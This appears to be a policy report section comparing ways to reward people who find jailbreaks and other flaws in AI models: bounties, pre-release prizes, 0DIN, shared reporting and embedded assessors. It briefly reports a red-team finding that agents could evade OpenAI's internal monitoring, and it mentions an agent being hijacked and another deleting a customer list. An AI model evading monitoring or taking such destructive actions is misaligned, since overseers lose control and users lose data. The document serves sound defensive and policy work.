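A builder could offer a prize before release for breaking the model and promise not to launch until the prize had gone unclaimed for, say, 30 days. If someone broke the model, the builder would pay, fix the weakness and restart the waiting period. A draft proposal by Breslav (2023) describes a similar scheme for advanced AI models, with open contests before deployment, a bounty proportional to the cost of training, and no deployment for models that fail.

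This design addresses the worry that a bounty will lead builders to release sooner, because here the bounty can only delay a release. Its main weakness is that 30 days without a jailbreak may mean only that nobody tried very hard. If testers find one jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average, as in the earlier example, a model has a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 hours of attacks but a 74% chance of surviving 300. A useful rule would therefore require a minimum number of hours from capable testers as well as a minimum number of days. The number of days matters too, since the system in Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 would have passed a five-day test but failed a seven-day one.

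The builder would have an incentive to make the test easy by offering a small prize or choosing testers who are unlikely to succeed. A competitor would have the opposite incentive, and if it knew of a jailbreak, it could wait until day 29 and have someone claim the prize, which would delay the builder by another month. Gemini 4 Argon's replacement arrived after only 48 days, so builders would probably resist even one such delay.

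*The Oracle's Gambit* gives a reason to accept some delay. In its model, the best length of early access for defenders balances the added protection against the downsides of waiting. A 30-day prize period would be easier to justify if defenders could also use the AI model during that time to repair their own software.

Anthropic let bounty participants attack a safeguard system in 2024 before deploying it, and a 2025 contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* included several unreleased models. Neither programme's organisers announced that a successful attack would stop a release.

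### Rewards as a share of the money at risk

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency. Anyone can look up how much it holds, so testers and builders can agree on what a thief could take. On Immunefi, a platform for bug bounties, bounties for critical flaws commonly pay 10% of the money at risk, up to a cap. In 2022 Wormhole, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains, paid $10 million through Immunefi for a single flaw and also lost more than $300 million to a thief.

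Suppose a thief values stolen money at 8% of its face value, because it is hard to spend and stealing it may lead to prison. A fixed reward of $100,000 for reporting the flaw is then worth more to the thief than stealing only if the contract holds less than $1.25 million. A reward of 10% of the money in the contract is worth more than stealing however much the contract holds. But if the project caps that reward at $1 million, stealing becomes more attractive once the contract holds more than $12.5 million. A cap therefore weakens the incentive to report flaws in the contracts that hold the most money.

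Paying a share of the money at risk also bases the reward on customers' money, whereas a builder setting the reward alone would mainly consider its own losses. The builder still has to agree to this, or someone has to require it. No independent study has turned up that compares thefts from projects with and without such rewards.

Large rewards also give testers more reason to submit weak reports. According to Oyama and colleagues, Sherlock, another platform for smart contracts, has since July 2023 withheld payouts from testers whose number or share of valid reports is too low.

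The idea could work for AI agents that handle money. In the earlier invoice example, attackers stole $7 million through an accounting service's agent. A 10% reward would have been $700,000, while OpenAI's safety bounty pays at most $7,500 for a hijacked agent. The service could estimate the amount at risk from the agent's spending limits, though these are a less certain measure than a balance on a blockchain. For a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon, there is no balance to measure.

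### Buyers who don't own the product

Mozilla's 0DIN buys flaws in other companies' models, including ordinary jailbreaks that OpenAI's public bounty excludes. Testers elsewhere must reveal a flaw before they know what it will earn. Under 0DIN's terms of 2 October 2026, a tester can first send a short summary that names the affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and what range of reward to expect. The tester then decides whether to hand over the details.

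0DIN also pays some testers who report a flaw after someone else has. If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within a week, they split the reward. For minor flaws, the second person gets half the reward and the third gets a fifth.

0DIN sends the builder an overview of the flaw, and the builder can ask for the full report. Meanwhile, it sells subscribers detection tools, the prompts that worked, and the models' responses. Companies have sold information about software flaws in a similar way for years. Security Affairs reported that Exodus Intelligence charged roughly $200,000 a year for details of the flaws it bought.

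A second buyer makes payment more likely to reveal flaws. But that buyer makes its money from people who want protection and earns more if they are worried.

### When a private buyer makes things worse

In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) showed that a single dominant company that buys flaws and sells protection to subscribers can leave users worse off than if nobody paid for flaws. In their model, a tester and an attacker race to find one flaw, which the company buys from the tester. Only the users who would lose the most in an attack subscribe.

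The company then has a reason to leak the flaw, because its subscribers are already safe and a leak puts everyone else in danger, which makes the subscription worth more. Kannan and Telang compare this with three alternatives: a company that doesn't leak, a public body that warns everyone but pays nobody, and a public body that warns everyone and also pays testers.

Their formulas give the following results for one set of values from their graphs, if nobody finds a flaw by chance. An attack costs each user between 0 and 100 units, with an average of about 33.

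| Who handles the flaw | Reward to the tester | Chance the attacker finds it first | Average loss per user, including fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body that doesn't pay | 0 | 42% | 13.9 |
| Company that leaks | 7.9 | 22% | 19.0 |
| Company that doesn't leak | 1.7 | 37% | 12.9 |
| Public body that pays | 6.4 | 25% | 8.4, plus 2.4 from taxpayers |

The leaking company pays testers the most and roughly halves the attacker's chance of finding the flaw first. But there is a 48% chance that the tester finds the flaw first and the company then leaks it, so users who don't subscribe, two thirds of all users in the model, face a 69% chance of attack. So a high reward does not prove that a market protects people.

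A company that doesn't leak does slightly better than the public body that pays nobody, but only while chance discoveries are rare. In this example, its advantage disappears once the tester and the attacker each have about a 12% chance of finding the flaw without trying. The public body would then get many reports for free and could warn everyone, whereas the company would still charge for its warnings, leaving most users without them.

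The result depends on one company dominating the market, facing no penalty for leaking, and leaking in a way that helps attackers more than it helps non-subscribers. Kannan and Telang didn't test the model on real companies.

0DIN doesn't appear to meet the most important condition, because it promises in its terms not to publish a flaw in a model until the flaw no longer matters much for mainstream models. For flaws in applications, it allows up to 120 days for a fix if the builder responds. It also tells builders about flaws for free, and a builder that fixes its model protects everyone, including non-subscribers. 0DIN doesn't dominate the market for every kind of flaw either, since builders run their own bounties.

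As in the model, some of 0DIN's users pay to be safe sooner. 0DIN shows 92 reports on its *Public Disclosures* page and hides another 790, and it offers customers "hundreds of days of early access". This gives it a reason to keep reports private for longer, which is almost the opposite of leaking them. 0DIN alone decides when a flaw in an AI model is harmless enough to publish. There is no evidence that it has delayed publication to please subscribers, but an outsider couldn't easily tell. Each new subscriber is also another person who could pass a working attack to someone else.

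People often find jailbreaks without being paid, and many post them on social media. By Kannan and Telang's reasoning, this strengthens the case for a free public service. 0DIN doesn't prevent anyone from setting one up, but it may attract testers who would otherwise have reported to the public service for nothing.

### Public money and compulsory programmes

The public buyer does best in Kannan and Telang's model because it both pays testers and warns everyone. A government can also pay for protection when builders lose too little from flaws to fund the search themselves. But the taxpayers who fund the purchases may not all benefit, and a government that buys flaws may be tempted to keep some for its own spies.

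The closest trial for AI is a contest that the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored in 2025. Because developers co-sponsored it, the contest doesn't show whether a government would fund the search for flaws on its own, or keep funding it year after year.

A government could instead make every builder run a bounty. This would most affect companies like the 36% of AI vendors for which Piao and colleagues found no disclosure policy. However, a reluctant builder could comply by offering a tiny reward and excluding nearly everything from the scope, so the law would need to set a minimum for both. Small builders might also struggle to pay for checking the reports.

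Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram proposed that the government issue tradable credits for security flaws. Schechter objected that the harm from a flaw depends on the machine and the data the flaw exposes, so officials can't easily set a common value in advance. The same objection would apply to a legal minimum reward for jailbreaks.

### Letting someone else judge the flaw

A builder can save money by calling a serious flaw minor. Ozment's trusted third party would remove that temptation by checking reports, ranking their severity and paying from money the builder had already deposited. Testers could also stay anonymous. This would make them more confident of payment and so more likely to report.

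The judge would know less about the product than the builder does. Ozment proposes requiring a working demonstration with every report, which is reasonable for software but awkward when the flaw is that a model gives a dangerous biological answer. Few people can judge such an answer, and even fewer of them work for neither a builder nor a government.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, compared three kinds of bounty for AI models. It gave the top rank to bounties in which independent organisations or governments set the standard for bad behaviour and the public tries to make models fail it. Expert panels organised by the models' builders came second. Setting the standard beforehand avoids many arguments over severity, but it can exclude new kinds of failure that nobody anticipated.

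Independent judging worked on a small scale in the 2025 contest, where government experts heard appeals. But they only had to decide whether an attack had met a fixed goal, which is much easier than deciding whether a flaw nobody has seen before is worth $500 or $50,000.

### One report for several builders

A flaw that affects five builders' models may earn a reward from only one of them. Suppose the flaw would cost each builder $30,000. Together they should be willing to pay up to $150,000 to learn about it, but no builder acting alone would pay more than $30,000, and each would prefer that another pay. Shared reporting can get the warning to all five, though it doesn't solve the payment problem.

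*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard report forms, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbour, and a system for sending reports to everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues then built such a system, FLARE-AI. People reporting a flaw first state whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the normal submission and directs them to the proper authorities.

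The other answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, though a detailed report can fill up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected models. The tester can send the file to dozens of builders, security agencies and databases at once, or download it and send it privately. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so there is no single collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

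Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers among them used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to clearer terms and an option to answer "unknown". These sessions tested whether people could use the form, but not whether it increases reporting or gets flaws fixed sooner. The premise about fixes depends on those effects.

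There may be many flaws to report. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. It argues that builders should make jailbreaks easy to report and should tell policymakers and users that they exist. If jailbreaks are that common, builders need a way to recognise related reports even more than they need another submission form. Sharing reports widely is also risky, because each extra recipient could leak an attack that still works.

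### Paying for access and time

A bounty pays for findings, so a tester has little reason to spend weeks learning how a builder's internal systems work, even if the builder allowed it. An embedded assessor works inside the company for an agreed period and can report that something looks weak without having to break it.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* states that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

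In an earlier test with this kind of access, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI has since started to monitor these runs for its most capable models.

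An outside bounty tester couldn't have found either problem, because both were inside the company. The case strongly supports the premise that outsiders find flaws the builder misses, provided the builder gives them internal access. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, six 40-hour weeks would cost $36,000, about as much as Anthropic's top reward for one jailbreak.

But a handful of assessors can't try as many different attacks as a crowd. They may also hesitate to embarrass the builder, which chooses whom to admit and can decline to renew an agreement. Even narrow redactions can matter. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

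*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes combining the two methods, with a hypothetical developer that hires contractors and also runs a bounty to get a wider range of attacks. The developer drops contractors who perform much worse than the others. The paper also proposes that no tester should own shares in the company or gain substantially from the model's release. This last rule would also make sense for embedded assessors and independent judges.

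### What each arrangement would miss

| Arrangement | Flaws it is likely to miss |
|---|---|
| Rising reward | Those worth more to an attacker than the current reward |
| Prize before release | Those that appear only in real use or after an update |
| Share of money at risk | Those that do harm without exposing money |
| 0DIN | Those that affect only little-used or older models |
| Public or compulsory programme | Those outside the categories that officials choose |
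| Independent judge | Those whose seriousness only an insider would recognise |
| Shared reporting | Those that nobody looks for without pay |
| Embedded assessors | Those outside the agreed scope, or that only an unusual attacker would think of |

A builder could fill some of these gaps by putting embedded assessors on its internal systems and running a contest for its public products. The gap left by 0DIN's rule that a flaw must affect the latest generation of models is harder to fill, because many businesses keep using older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, that attackers can still target.

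Most of these arrangements could miss accidents, as ordinary bounties do. FLARE-AI accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks, but to file one, a small business owner whose agent deleted the customer list would have to know that FLARE-AI exists.
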